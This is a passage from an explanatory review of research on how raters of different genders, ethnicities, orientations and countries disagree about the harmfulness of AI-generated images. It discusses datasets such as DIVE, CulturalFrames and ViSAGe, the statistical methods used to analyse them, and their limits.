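Suppose 40% of people in every ethnic group would score a picture 4 and the rest would score it 0, so the groups don't differ at all. About 18% of the time, at least four of the six Black raters will happen to score it 4, and their pool will flag it in every draw. The larger pool of about 26 other raters usually won't. With a cut-off of 2, around 15% of such pictures would be flagged only by the Black raters. The count of such pictures in DIVE therefore needs a comparison with shuffled ethnic labels, like the one behind the GAI's p-values, but the preprint doesn't report one. The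 example doesn't show that the 24 to 28 pairs are due to luck, because DIVE doesn't consist entirely of pictures like this. The preprint also doesn't give the cut-off, and a different one would change the counts.

The result for women is less prone to this problem because about 16 women and 16 men saw each picture. It is also consistent with women's higher average scores.

### Reasons in the raters' own words

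DIVE's scores show that two groups differ but not why, so researchers look for reasons in the raters' written comments. *Just a Strange Pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 5,372 comments, equal to 16.8% of the ratings. This is about twice the share in the 2024 analysis, possibly because the newer count includes the explanations raters had to give when they chose "other". A third of the raters wrote nothing, while 90 commented on more than 20 pictures each. Those 90 must have written at least 35% of the comments, so the themes may partly reflect this minority's concerns.

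Many comments describe reactions that the form had no category for. Raters mentioned fear 233 times, more than any other emotion. Nearly half of these mentions were about violent content, and the next largest group was about pictures that the raters had marked as not harmful. One rater of a picture with red paint wrote, "Scary without knowing it is paint. Most would assume blood". Others were disturbed by faces that the image model had distorted, or worried that a child hanging from a rail might fall. Anger was also common, often about stereotypes.

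A rater may give a picture a 3 because it demeans someone or because the model drew a face badly, and the reason is unclear unless the rater explains it. A reward model trained on the scores alone could learn to treat some drawing errors as safety violations. The form's harm categories help distinguish these reasons only when one of the categories fits.

Wang and colleagues also used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to label the moral concerns in the comments, such as care for others or "purity", which is related to disgust. They conclude that purity shaped raters' views of harm beyond what the instructions asked for. The evidence for this is weak because GPT-4o's labels were inaccurate. On a test set of Reddit posts that trained people had labelled, GPT-4o was right about only 31% of the posts it marked as being about purity, and it missed 80% of the posts that were about purity. It did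 better on care but still missed more than half of the posts about it.

Few of the comments help to explain the differences between groups. In 2024, Rastogi and colleagues had a language model summarise comments by Black, East Asian and White women, three groups they chose based on their GAIs. They left out South Asian women, who had the highest GAI of the four. All three groups raised similar concerns, but White women mentioned a wider range of stereotypes, including some about nationalities and professions. White women also used the word "people" more often, in phrases such as "to some people". It made up 1.1% of their words, against 0.7% for each of the other two groups.

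The researchers suggest that women may consider harm to others more often, which could help explain their higher scores. But they didn't compare the women's comments with men's, and the gap between women and men was larger when raters judged harm to themselves than when they judged harm to others. We would expect the opposite if women scored higher because they were thinking of other people.

### People and pictures outside the sample

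Rastogi and colleagues recruited only people in Britain and the United States, although the public file also lists Mexico among the raters' countries of residence. A "South Asian" rater in DIVE may have grown up in Leicester or moved there from Mumbai last year. The differences between ethnic groups are therefore differences among English speakers in two countries, and they can't be used to measure differences between regions. The file also records raters' nationality and country of birth, so researchers could compare people born abroad with those born in Britain or the United States, though splitting the groups further would leave few raters in each.

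Judging some of the pictures required knowledge that few of the raters are likely to have had. One prompt describes an elderly janitor eating what the Igbo people of Nigeria call "Aki na Ukwa", and another describes a Workers' Day celebration in Nigeria. A rater without that knowledge may answer "unsure" or 0, and that 0 looks the same as one from a rater who understood the picture and found it harmless.

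DIVE has no group of non-binary raters because Prolific didn't have enough non-binary participants to cover every combination of age and ethnicity. Its prompts don't mention non-binary people either, so the data can't show how raters judge images of them.

DIVE also mixes the effect of each prompt with the effect of its picture. If women object more than men to the picture generated from "beautiful secretary", they may dislike the picture itself or how the model depicted a secretary. A developer would need to know which, because a filter that checks only the finished picture could catch the first problem but not the second. Rastogi and colleagues propose a controlled experiment to separate the two effects. One version would show the same picture to some raters with its original prompt, to others with a neutral prompt, and to a third group with no prompt.

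## How much of the disagreement demographics explain

In DIVE, women gave higher scores than men and Black raters gave higher scores than White raters, but people within each group disagreed with each other far more than the group averages differed. Saakyan and colleagues quantified this comparison with multilevel models of eight safety datasets, two of which, DIVE and CulturalFrames, contain generated images. Of the 1,062 candidate records they found, only these eight had ratings along with the raters' demographics and some information about their country.

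Saakyan and colleagues also tested the effect of culture. The World Values Survey collects views on topics such as religion, family and tolerance from people in many countries, and political scientists use the answers to sort countries into cultural zones, such as "Confucian", "Latin America" and "English-Speaking". DIVE's raters lived in Britain or the United States, so the researchers assigned each rater to the zone of their country of birth.

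### Variance between raters

The table shows how much the rater variance shrinks when the model includes the raters' groups.

| Dataset | Demographics | Cultural zone | Zone added to demographics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | 8.9% | 2.6% | None (p = 0.581) |
| CulturalFrames | 4.4% (p = 0.134) | 18.4% | 18.5% |
| Six text datasets | 0.8% to 10.5% | 0.4% to 7.6% | 1.1% to 6.5% |

(For the text datasets, the 10.5% and the 0.4% are not statistically significant.)

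In DIVE, the rater variance falls from about 0.36 to 0.33 when the model includes age, gender and ethnicity. The error variance is 0.97, so people's scores for the same picture have a total variance of about 1.33. The three traits account for roughly 2.4% of that total.

The 2.4% figure covers only raters' average strictness. The model doesn't include interactions between raters' traits and the type of picture, so demographics could explain more of the disagreement.

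Cultural zone predicts DIVE's ratings on its own but doesn't add significantly to what demographics predict, probably because the two overlap. Raters born in the "African-Islamic" zone scored pictures 0.33 points higher than those born in the "English-Speaking" zone. When the model includes both zone and demographics, that gap shrinks to 0.18, and the estimate for Black raters shrinks too. Presumably many raters born in that zone are Black, which makes the effects of zone and ethnicity hard to separate.

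CulturalFrames has the largest effect of culture in the table, but because of its nested design, some or all of the 18.4% could come from the pictures. If one zone had worse pictures, adding zones to the model could shrink the rater variance even if all the raters were equally strict. The 18.4% shows that the rate of complaints differs between zones, not that people from different zones would disagree about the same picture, so it isn't comparable to DIVE's 2.6%.

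Text datasets in which people from several countries rated the same items provide better evidence that culture matters. In D3, the 21-country set of social media comments, adding zones after age and gender reduced the rater variance by a further 4.8%. D3 has no data on ethnicity, so ethnicity might explain some of that effect.

### Predicting one person and predicting an average

The same DIVE model estimates that women score pictures 0.25 points higher than men of the same age group and ethnicity (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.34). This difference is clearly detectable, but knowing a rater's gender does little to predict that person's scores.

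Knowing a new rater's age, gender and ethnicity reduces the typical error in predicting their strictness from about 0.60 points, the square root of the rater variance, to about 0.57. Assuming strictness follows a bell curve, as in the model, a randomly chosen woman is stricter than a randomly chosen man of the same age group and ethnicity about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if gender made no difference.

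Gender affects a large pool's average score, but it is a poor guide to how any one rater will score a particular picture. Averaging largely cancels out individual habits and leaves the gap between the groups. If 100 women were compared with 100 men, the women would be stricter on average more than 99% of the time. Replacing an all-male pool with an all-female one would raise the average by about a quarter of a point on DIVE's scale from 0 to 4, but going from 50% women to 60% would raise it by only 0.025.

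### Pictures that only one culture finds unsafe

A small average difference can still change the labels of particular pictures. To count such pictures, Saakyan and colleagues divided countries into quadrants using two World Values Survey scales. One scale runs from traditional values (religion, family and deference to authority) to secular ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance and political participation. They call an item culturally sensitive if exactly one quadrant would find it unsafe.

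A quadrant counts for a picture only if it has at least three raters there, and if those raters don't all share a gender, an age group or an ethnicity. Take a picture with two such quadrants:

1. Three raters from the traditional-survival quadrant score the picture 0, 1 and 1. Of 20 raters from the secular-self-expression quadrant, seven score it 3 and 13 score it 0.
2. Any score above 0 counts as unsafe, so the votes are 2 out of 3 and 7 out of 20.
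3. For each quadrant, the method estimates the probability that most people in it would find the picture unsafe. It starts by treating every possible rate of "unsafe" votes as equally likely, then updates on the votes. The results are 0.688 for the first quadrant and 0.095 for the second.
4. The probability that only the first quadrant finds the picture unsafe is 0.688 × (1 − 0.095), or 0.62.
5. This is above 0.5, so the picture is culturally sensitive.

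By this method, 123 of DIVE's 887 valid prompt-image pairs (13.9%) are culturally sensitive. The traditional-survival quadrant alone flagged 85 of them.

Two choices have a large effect on this figure. The first is to treat any score above 0 as unsafe, which Saakyan and colleagues did to avoid missing harmful items. In the example, the quadrant that "finds the picture unsafe" gave it a lower average score (0.67) than the quadrant that "finds it safe" (1.05). When the researchers applied the same rule to a text dataset about how upsetting people find 66 harmful topics, every topic counted as unsafe, so they had to raise the threshold to 3.

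The second choice is the cut-off of 0.5, or "more likely than not". Raising it to 0.7 reduces DIVE's share to 5.6% (about 50 pairs), and 0.8 reduces it to 1.8% (about 16). The example would be excluded at 0.7, since two votes out of three cannot give a probability above 0.69. But a strict cut-off can remove real differences when a quadrant has too few raters to establish them.

Chance may account for some of the 123 pairs, as with the small pools in DIVE's five-rater simulation. If 40% of people in each quadrant would score a picture above 0, and three raters from one quadrant and 20 from the other saw it, there would still be about a 22% chance that the method classed it as unsafe for the smaller group only. The published analysis varies the cut-offs but doesn't test how many pairs would appear if the raters' countries of birth were shuffled.

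The count also doesn't separate culture from demographics. A quadrant passes the filter if two of its three raters are Black and the third is not, so some "culturally sensitive" pairs may reflect ethnicity. Saakyan and colleagues acknowledge that the filter only reduces this problem. The overlap between culture and ethnicity may help explain why DIVE has 123 such pairs even though cultural zone adds nothing significant to its regression.

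### Seeing more harm or using the scale differently

Two groups may give a picture different scores because one sees more harm in it, or because they use the rating scale differently. Mishra and colleagues investigate this by comparing each group's scores with a reference that labels every picture safe or unsafe. They use two references, one from DIVE's policy raters and one from the crowd raters outside the group being compared, and two metrics that run from 0 to 1.

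Monotonic precision area measures whether each step up the scale means more harm. It uses the share of pictures at each of the group's scores that are unsafe according to the reference. If the shares for scores 0 to 4 are 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, the share rises with every point and the metric is 0.67. If they are 10%, 50%, 50%, 50% and 90%, a picture scored 3 is no more likely to be unsafe than one scored 1, and the metric is 0.53.

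Weighted recall area is the probability that the group gave a randomly chosen unsafe picture a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. It resembles the Mann-Whitney statistic, except that ties count as zero, so a group that gives most pictures the same score does badly.

Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest monotonic precision area when compared with the policy raters, but their weighted recall area was similar to other groups'. They separated the policy's unsafe pictures from its safe ones about as well as other groups did, but finer differences in their scores did not follow the policy. Among East Asian raters as a whole, for example, pictures scored 3 were not consistently more likely to be unsafe under the policy than pictures scored 1.

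When the crowd was the reference, groups of Black raters scored lowest on both metrics, which they had not done when the policy raters were the reference. A group uses the scale the same way whichever reference it is compared with, so this shift suggests that Black raters differ from the rest of the crowd in which pictures they consider more harmful. This fits their low agreement with raters outside their group in DIVE. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the written policy may cover harms to marginalised groups that the crowd's collective judgment misses.

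Women and men, by contrast, had similar monotonic precision areas against the policy raters for every type of harm (0.24 for both on bias), and Mishra and colleagues saw no significant gender differences. Women's higher scores could therefore come partly from a general tendency to score higher, although two groups can follow a policy equally well and still disagree about individual images.

The crowd's scores as a whole followed the policy less closely for bias than for sexual or violent content. Mishra and colleagues report that Latinx and Black raters were the most responsive to bias. But on the measure that combines the two metrics, Black raters scored 0.296 and White raters 0.294, which are indistinguishable given a margin of error of up to 0.01.

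A low value on either metric means only that a group's scores don't follow the chosen reference, and Mishra and colleagues warn against using the metrics to exclude groups. With the crowd as the reference, doing so would remove Black raters first. The researchers do propose selecting the most responsive raters within every group to improve a written policy's labels. This keeps each group in the pool but favours the members who agree most with the policy.

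### Attitudes and experience

Most of the differences in strictness between DIVE's raters remain after the model accounts for demographics. Fleisig and colleagues argue that researchers have relied too much on demographics to explain disagreement. They cite a hate speech study in which gender, age, education and sexual orientation did not individually predict disagreement well, and another in which race helped predict it but gender and education did not. Some disagreement has little to do with values, as when Venezuelan workers made apparent errors in labelling images because a word's Spanish translation covered a slightly different set of objects.

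Raters' beliefs are another possible explanation for their disagreement. In *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes*, Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024) had 43 people in Britain label online texts as sexist or not, and surveyed their attitudes. People with high scores for social dominance (approval of hierarchies between groups) were less likely to label a text sexist than people with moderate scores. For people with high scores for hostile neosexism, which includes the belief that feminist changes are unfair to men, the odds of using the label were almost 80% lower than for moderate scorers. People who scored high on authoritarianism were more likely to use the label, possibly because authoritarian views often go with protective attitudes towards women.

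All three effects remained significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.039), while the effect of gender did not (p = 0.073). But these p-values are too close to show that attitudes predict labels better than gender does. The sample was also small, and raters agreed barely more than they would by chance (alpha = 0.02). The authoritarianism result is uneven too, since people with "very high" scores did not differ significantly from those with moderate ones.

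Jiang and colleagues also cite larger studies of text. In one, crowd workers with racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. In another, by Davani and others (2024), individual moral values influenced how offensive people found a comment, although differences between cultures remained. Saakyan and colleagues cite the Davani study as evidence that moral values predict safety labels better than broad demographic groups do.

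Raters' demographics and psychological traits together may still leave most of their disagreement unexplained. In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful each of 150 text prompts was, from 0 to 100. The researchers recorded ten demographic traits and 21 psychological measures, including moral values and empathy, and condensed the psychological measures into three factors. Ten of the 13 resulting predictors were significant, but together they explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings. Allowing one trait to change the effect of another, such as education strengthening the effect of empathy, raised this to 6.9%. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved harm to a child, explained 27%.

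The figure for traits is low partly because the researchers chose prompts ranging from harmless to clearly dangerous, so much of the variation in scores had to come from the prompts. Still, the individual results support Fleisig and colleagues' point about experience. People who had encountered more toxic behaviour online and frequent social media users gave higher ratings. Men and people with more education gave lower ones. Race and ethnicity did not predict ratings on their own, but they slightly changed how much weight raters gave to harm to children.

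Demographics are easier to recruit by than neosexism, because recruitment platforms already record them, while a developer who wants to balance a pool by neosexism has to survey everyone first. Fleisig and colleagues also argue for recruiting varied groups whether or not demographics predict ratings. They say people from different backgrounds should have a say even if they usually agree, and may disagree on a specific topic that makes up only a small part of the dataset.

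### Whether text results apply to pictures

The evidence on attitudes comes from text, and people may judge a picture differently from a description of the same thing. *FVH-BENCH* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers images that could help someone cause harm even if nothing in them looks violent or sexual, such as a diagram of a dangerous procedure or a forged record. Human raters judged that the images gave more support to the harmful purpose than text versions of the same material. Ratings of text may therefore understate how harmful people find the equivalent picture, at least for diagrams and fake documents. The medium might affect ratings of stereotypes and nudity differently, since they raise different concerns.

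To find out whether groups disagree more about pictures than about text, researchers would need to show the same groups a picture and a text version of each item, then check whether the gap between the groups changes. A higher average rating for pictures doesn't show more disagreement, because if women and men both rate the picture one point higher than the text, the gap between them stays the same. Comparing DIVE with *PLURIHARMS* can't isolate the effect of the medium either, since the two studies used different raters, items and scales.

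## Surveys and laboratory ratings of sexual and violent images

DIVE's raters judged how harmful each picture was. Psychologists and survey researchers have instead asked people how sexual and violent material makes them feel, whether it is acceptable to make or share, and how severe it is compared with other harms.

Answers in these studies can differ from safety labels. A viewer may enjoy a picture of a couple having sex, think adults should be free to publish it and consider it far less serious than fraud, but still label it "unsafe" because a policy bans explicit images. If he learns that someone used software to put a colleague's face on the woman, he may call the same picture a serious wrong. These studies can suggest why groups label pictures differently, but their scores can't replace safety labels.

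### How sexual pictures feel to different viewers

Psychologists who study emotion use standard sets of pictures with published average ratings, so they can choose pictures with a known effect. The best-known set, the International Affective Picture System, has only a few sexual pictures, all decades old. *Erotic subset for the Nencki Affective Picture System (NAPS ERO)* (Wierzba, Riegel and colleagues, 2015) therefore added 200 erotic photographs to a newer Polish set. Eighty people in Warsaw, mostly students and young graduates, rated every photograph from 1 (very negative emotions) to 9 (very positive). The table divides them into four groups of 20.

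| Pictures of | Straight women | Straight men | Lesbians | Gay men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man and a woman | 6.55 | 5.96 | 5.26 | 6.21 |
| Two men | 4.77 | 3.47 | 5.13 | 6.88 |
| Two women | 5.09 | 5.56 | 6.73 | 5.75 |
| One man | 5.64 | 3.91 | 4.39 | 6.88 |
| One woman | 5.46 | 6.96 | 6.80 | 5.27 |

Sexual orientation affects these ratings at least as much as gender does. Gay men rated pictures of two men 3.4 points higher than straight men did, about twice the largest gap between straight men and straight women. If a researcher recorded only gender and pooled these equally sized groups, men would average 5.2 on those pictures and women 5.0, which would hide the disagreement among the men. If most raters were straight, men would look much more negative than women. DIVE balanced its raters by gender, age and ethnicity but not by orientation, so its gender gap on explicit pictures may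 depend partly on the mix of orientations in each group.

Straight women in Warsaw rated pictures of a man and a woman 0.6 points higher for pleasantness than straight men did. *The standardization of a new Explicit Pornographic Picture Set (EPPS)* (Prantner, Giménez-García and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite in Spain. Its 319 raters had an average age of 23, and most were students or graduates. Each rated 48 of 192 pornographic pictures, plus 24 control pictures. They also scored disgust, from 1 (none) to 9 (extreme), and moral acceptance, from 1 ("absolutely immoral") to 9 ("totally acceptable"). The table averages the study's category scores, giving each category equal weight.

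| Raters | Man and woman: pleasantness | Disgust | Acceptance | Only men: pleasantness | Disgust | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men attracted only to women | 7.0 | 1.9 | 8.0 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 7.1 |
| Men with some attraction to men | 6.0 | 2.0 | 8.2 | 6.7 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
| Women attracted only to men | 6.0 | 2.3 | 7.6 | 4.9 | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| Women with some attraction to women | 6.2 | 2.0 | 8.1 | 5.5 | 2.2 | 8.1 |

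Men attracted only to women rated pictures of men nearly four points less pleasant than pictures of a man and a woman, but only about one point less acceptable. Many apparently disliked the pictures of men without thinking them wrong.

The Spanish results only partly match women's higher harm scores in DIVE. Women attracted only to men rated all four categories of man-and-woman pictures significantly less pleasant than men attracted only to women did, but they rated only one category significantly less acceptable. The men were more disgusted than the women by pictures of men. So whether women react more negatively than men to sexual pictures depends on who is in them. Since DIVE's prompts mention women more often than men, a set with more pictures of men might have produced a different gender gap.

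The effect sizes in the Spanish study are very large because Prantner and colleagues calculated them from the pictures' average scores, so they don't show how much individual men and women differ. Cohen's $d$ is the gap between two averages divided by a standard deviation, a measure of spread. The spread between the pictures' average scores is small because averaging removes most differences between people. In one category, the men's average was 7.41 and the women's 5.94, with a $d$ of 2.36. Among individuals, a $d$ that large would mean that a randomly chosen man would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen woman about 95% of the time. If individual scores had a standard deviation of two points, for example, $d$ would be about 0.7 and the figure would be about 70%.

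The same caution applies to the study's reliability figures. When the researchers split the raters into two halves, the halves' average pleasantness scores matched almost perfectly, with corrected correlations of 0.96 to 0.99. If two individuals agree at a level $\rho$, the reliability of an average over $n$ people is roughly

$$\frac{n\rho}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With 68 raters per picture, as in the Spanish study, the average rating would have a reliability of 0.96 even if agreement were as low as DIVE's 0.24. The average can therefore be stable even when people disagree a great deal about each picture.

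These picture sets provide less evidence about reactions to violence. One category in the Spanish set mixes sexual violence, bondage and fetishes. The four groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of pleasantness, disgust or acceptance for this category, but it is too mixed to show how each group reacts to violence alone. The control pictures included mutilation, sports and neutral scenes. Across these controls, pleasantness and moral acceptance were almost perfectly correlated (0.98), compared with 0.77 across the sexual pictures. Feelings and moral judgments may be easier to separate for sex than for gore, though a few extremely unpleasant pictures among the 24 controls can produce a high correlation on their own.

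### Fake sexual images of real people

Viewers of the Spanish set could judge a picture by looking at it. Much of the objection to a deepfake, a realistic fake image or video of a real person, is that the person didn't consent, which may not be visible.

*Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries in 2023. Only 28% knew even a little about deepfake pornography, so the survey first explained it in words. Respondents then rated whether various acts should be crimes, from −2 ("definitely should not") to 2 ("definitely should"). The average rating was above zero for every act in every country.

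Respondents' ratings depended much more on what someone did with an image than on whom it showed. They rated sharing a fake of an ordinary person 0.68 points higher than viewing one, and paying someone to make it 0.33 points higher than making it oneself. They rated sharing real intimate images 0.27 points worse than sharing fake ones. Whether the victim was a celebrity changed the scores for viewing or paying for a fake by only 0.03 points.

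Countries also agreed closely that victims have reason to be upset. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), average agreement that people "shouldn't get upset" about an altered video made without their permission ranged from 1.4 in Denmark and Spain to 1.8 in Australia, South Korea and the United States. The median was 1 everywhere, so at least half the respondents in each country strongly disagreed. Because so many answers were at the end of the scale, countries had little room to differ, and a different question might have separated them more. The small differences did not match the countries' laws. Denmark and Spain had no legal protection against such images at the time, while South Korea banned them.

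Across the ten countries, Umbach and colleagues found that men considered these acts less deserving of criminal punishment than women did, a gender gap in the same direction as DIVE's. Having been a victim is unlikely to explain the gap in the survey, because men were also more likely to report that someone had made, shared or threatened to share a fake of them. Only 2.2% of all respondents reported this, too few to move the averages much.

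In *Violation of my body* (2024), Brigham and colleagues asked 315 American adults to imagine that someone had made a deepfake of them, in some cases a sexual one. Most respondents strongly opposed making such images and opposed sharing them even more. Some found seeking them out more acceptable. Answers also varied with the respondent's gender and relationship to the imagined creator.

Brigham's respondents judged images of themselves, so a difference between the men and women could reflect how much harm they expect from being depicted, rather than how much they care about harm to others. DIVE's question about harm to oneself instead asks how harmful the rater personally finds a picture of someone else. The ten-country survey is closer to DIVE in this respect, since its questions about crime concerned other people.

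Neither survey tested whether people would recognise the harm in an actual picture. A rater who sees a generated nude may not know whether the woman is real, because a fake of a private person can look just like a picture of an invented one. To label such images according to the objections in these surveys, a developer would have to tell raters who each image shows and whether she consented.

### Sexual content compared with other harms

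Even when almost everyone objects to something, they may disagree about how urgently to deal with it. In *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021) asked 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries about 66 kinds of harmful content. Each person read 33 short scenarios without pictures. For each one, they stated how much they would fine the person who posted the content and how much Facebook should spend to remove it ahead of other content.

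People have different currencies and different ideas of a large sum, so the researchers rescaled each person's amounts. An amount $x$ became

$$x' = 550{,}000 \times \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

Someone whose fines ranged from 10 to 1,000 dollars would get a score of 275,000 for a fine of 505 dollars, and so would someone who charged a hundred times as much for everything. The researchers averaged the scores for fines and removal, then ranked the 66 kinds of content in each country. The ranks show what people would deal with first but not how strict they are overall, so they can't be used to check DIVE's differences in average harm scores.

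The table shows the median rank of several topics, where 1 is the most severe and 66 the least.

| Topic | Ranked most severe in | Ranked least severe in | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam and platform abuse | Indonesia, Vietnam (56.5) | Egypt, Turkey (61.5) | 5 |
| Financial harm | Vietnam (15) | Egypt (22) | 7 |
| Harm to vulnerable groups, such as children | United States (5.5) | Egypt (18.5) | 13 |
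| Sexual content | Egypt (21.5) | Vietnam (43.5) | 22 |
| Violence | United States (23) | Philippines (46) | 23 |
| Regulated goods, such as drugs | Vietnam (23) | Egypt (48.5) | 25.5 |
| Mass-scale harm, such as terrorism | Egypt (15) | Turkey (42) | 27 |

Countries agreed about as much on sexual content as on violence, and less than on fraud or spam. Six of the eight countries gave sexual content a median rank between 30.5 and 39.5, with Egypt well above that range and Vietnam a little below it. For violence, the United States and Brazil (27) were lower than the other six (40 to 46).

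A topic's median can hide disagreement about the kinds of content within it. The ranks for adult sexual activity and sexually explicit language each differed by up to 43 places between countries, and those for graphic violence showing mutilated people differed by up to 39. These figures compare only the countries with the highest and lowest ranks and are based on about 100 ratings per country for each kind of content, so chance probably increased some of them.

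Large differences in rank can also correspond to modest differences in severity. Jiang and colleagues found that severity rose roughly exponentially with rank in each country, by about 3% per place in the United States. Egypt and Vietnam ranked sexual content 22 places apart, which corresponds to a 1.7- to 2-fold difference in severity at those two countries' rates.

The choice of scale also affected how far apart the harms were rated. The same respondents rated how upsetting each scenario was on a five-point scale. Americans' average for child exploitation images was only 1.9 times their average for clickbait on this scale, but nearly 15 times on the money measure. Rescaling exaggerates the money ratio because it sets each person's lowest amount to zero. A five-point scale can understate differences, because a rater who gives one picture the top score cannot score a far worse one higher.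 DIVE's scale from 0 to 4 has the same limit.

The researchers warn against explaining a country's ranking by its supposed culture, since their survey didn't ask people for reasons. They also took the 66 categories from social media companies' rules, which mostly reflect American concerns, and translated them. Still, the results suggest that priorities differ between countries in ways that DIVE, whose raters lived in Britain and the United States, could not detect. Americans ranked violence as more severe than sexual content (23 against 32), while Egyptians ranked sexual content as far more severe than violence (21.5 against 43). A company that used American priorities to decide which filter to improve first would start with the violence filter, which Egyptian users consider less urgent.

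## Stereotypes in generated images seen from different regions

The survey of Facebook users relied on written scenarios, so it couldn't test whether people notice a stereotype in a picture. People from different regions might recognise different stereotypes in the same generated image, and members of the group it depicts (insiders) might find it more offensive than outsiders do.

To find out, researchers could ask people from two countries to rate the same pictures of both countries. Suppose the average scores, from 0 (harmless) to 4, were these:

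| | Brazilian raters | Japanese raters |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures of Brazil | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Pictures of Japan | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Each row compares two groups of raters looking at the same pictures, and each column compares two depicted groups rated by the same people. Brazilian raters score the pictures of Brazil a full point higher than Japanese raters do, and Japanese raters score the pictures of Japan slightly higher than Brazilian raters do, so in both cases the raters from the depicted country object more. The gap between 2.0 and 1.4 combines the difference between raters with the difference between depicted groups, as in any nested design.

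Any of these comparisons could produce a map that shades countries by how offensive their pictures are. Two large studies of stereotypes in generated images each cover only part of such a table.

### Stereotypes of 135 nationalities

*ViSAGe* (Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2024) looked for known stereotypes in generated pictures of 135 national groups. It started from SeeGULL, an earlier text dataset that pairs nationalities with stereotypical attributes, such as Mexicans with sombreros or Germans with practicality.

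Many of SeeGULL's 1,994 attributes can't be seen in a picture, so the researchers asked three people whether an image could show each one, and kept the 385 that all three said it could. These include "sombrero" and "dark skin", but also "poor", which a viewer has to infer from clothes or surroundings. The three identified as Asian, European and North American. None of them represented Africa or South America, where the study later found some of the most offensive depictions.

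The researchers then used Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image model from 2022, to make 15 pictures of each group from neutral prompts, such as one asking for a photo of a person of that nationality. Three raters saw each picture with a list of attributes. Half of the attributes were SeeGULL's stereotypes of that nationality, and the rest were picked at random from visual attributes that were not stereotypes of it. The raters ticked every attribute they could see and drew boxes around the evidence. They did not know which nationality the prompt named, so a rater who ticked "poor" for a picture of a Bangladeshi person was judging how the person looked, not whether the picture stereotyped Bangladeshis.

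On average, raters were three times as likely to tick a stereotypical attribute as a random one. They ticked "poor" about half the time it appeared beside a picture of a Bangladeshi. For pictures of Sudanese people, they ticked 38% of the stereotypical attributes and 1% of the random ones.

Some of the high ratios come from very small percentages. Stereotypes of Nigerians were 27 times as likely as random attributes to appear, but raters ticked them only 8% of the time. In pictures of French, Chilean and Spanish people, random attributes appeared more often than stereotypes. The results also seem sensitive to wording. The study's tables list "Nepali" and "Nepal" separately, although both refer to the same nationality. Stereotypes were about six times as likely as random attributes for "Nepali", but less likely for "Nepal".

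Jha and colleagues also report that depictions of people from Africa, South America and South East Asia are more offensive than others. But nobody rated how offensive the pictures were. The researchers took offensiveness ratings of the words from SeeGULL and calculated, for each nationality,

$$O = L \times \bar{o}$$

where $L$ is how often its stereotypes appeared in the pictures, and $\bar{o}$ is the average offensiveness rating of the stereotypes that raters found there. If stereotypes appeared 20% of the time and their average rating was 2, the score would be 0.4.

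Jordanians, Uruguayans, Gabonese, Laotians and Albanians had the highest scores. Stereotypes appeared only 2% of the time for Jordanians, 4% for Albanians and 5% for Gabonese, so their high scores must depend mostly on how offensive the words are. A word's rating may not match how people react to a picture.

All these regional differences are between the groups depicted, as in a single column of the table above. The published analysis doesn't compare raters of different nationalities, so it doesn't show whether Gabonese people find pictures of Gabonese people more offensive than Swedes do. According to the main text, the raters lived in the United States and identified with various nationalities, but an appendix describes them as diverse in region of residence.

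A further test used software instead of raters. It compared pictures generated from a neutral prompt with pictures of, for example, "a poor Bangladeshi person" and "a rich Bangladeshi person", and measured which set the neutral pictures resembled more. For 121 of the 135 groups, the neutral pictures were closer to the stereotype. Even the "rich" pictures of Bangladeshis looked much like the others, whereas pictures of rich and poor Swiss people looked quite different.

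### Raters from the country in the picture

For *CulturalFrames*, Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) recruited raters from ten countries: Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, Germany, India, Iran, Japan, Poland and South Africa. Raters had to be nationals who were born in the country, had spent most of their childhood there and still lived there, though the researchers relaxed the residence rule for China to find enough people.

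The 983 prompts describe everyday scenes involving family, greetings, etiquette, religion or important dates. A language model wrote them from statements in the Cultural Atlas, an educational guide to national customs, and three people who knew the culture checked each one. Four image models then produced 3,637 pictures. One, Google's Imagen3, refused 29.5% of the prompts, mostly because of a policy against depicting children, so its results lack many family scenes.

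Three raters judged each picture's match to its prompt, its quality and its overall merit, and whether it contained a stereotype. They scored the match 0, 0.5 or 1 and said whether any problem involved something explicit or implicit. In "a bride and groom exchanging vows at their Hindu wedding", the couple is explicit, while the sacred fire and the priest are implicit because someone who knows such weddings would expect them even though the prompt doesn't mention them.

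Raters gave less than full marks 44% of the time. Explicit elements were at fault in 68% of those cases (about 30% of all ratings) and implicit elements in 49% (about 22% of all ratings); some cases involved both.

Raters' complaints varied between countries. In Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil, about two-thirds of comments concerned explicit elements. In Japan and Iran, only about a third did, and most complaints were about missing rituals, clothing or local settings. An outsider could easily miss these omissions, because the picture might still contain everything the prompt asked for.

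Raters marked between 10% and 16% of pictures as stereotypical, depending on the model. They did so most often for Asian countries, particularly Japan and Iran. But each country's raters judged only its own pictures, so there are at least two explanations:

- The raters may have been stricter. Those in Asian countries also tended to give lower scores on other questions, including image quality.
- The pictures may have been more stereotypical. Software found that Imagen3's pictures of Asian countries formed distinct visual clusters, while those of other regions did not. European and South American raters struggled to find anything specific to their country, and a generic street scene gives a rater little to call a national stereotype.

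The effect of cultural zone that Saakyan and colleagues found in these ratings is ambiguous in the same way. CulturalFrames would supply only two of the numbers in the table of Brazilian and Japanese raters, the 2.0 and the 1.4.

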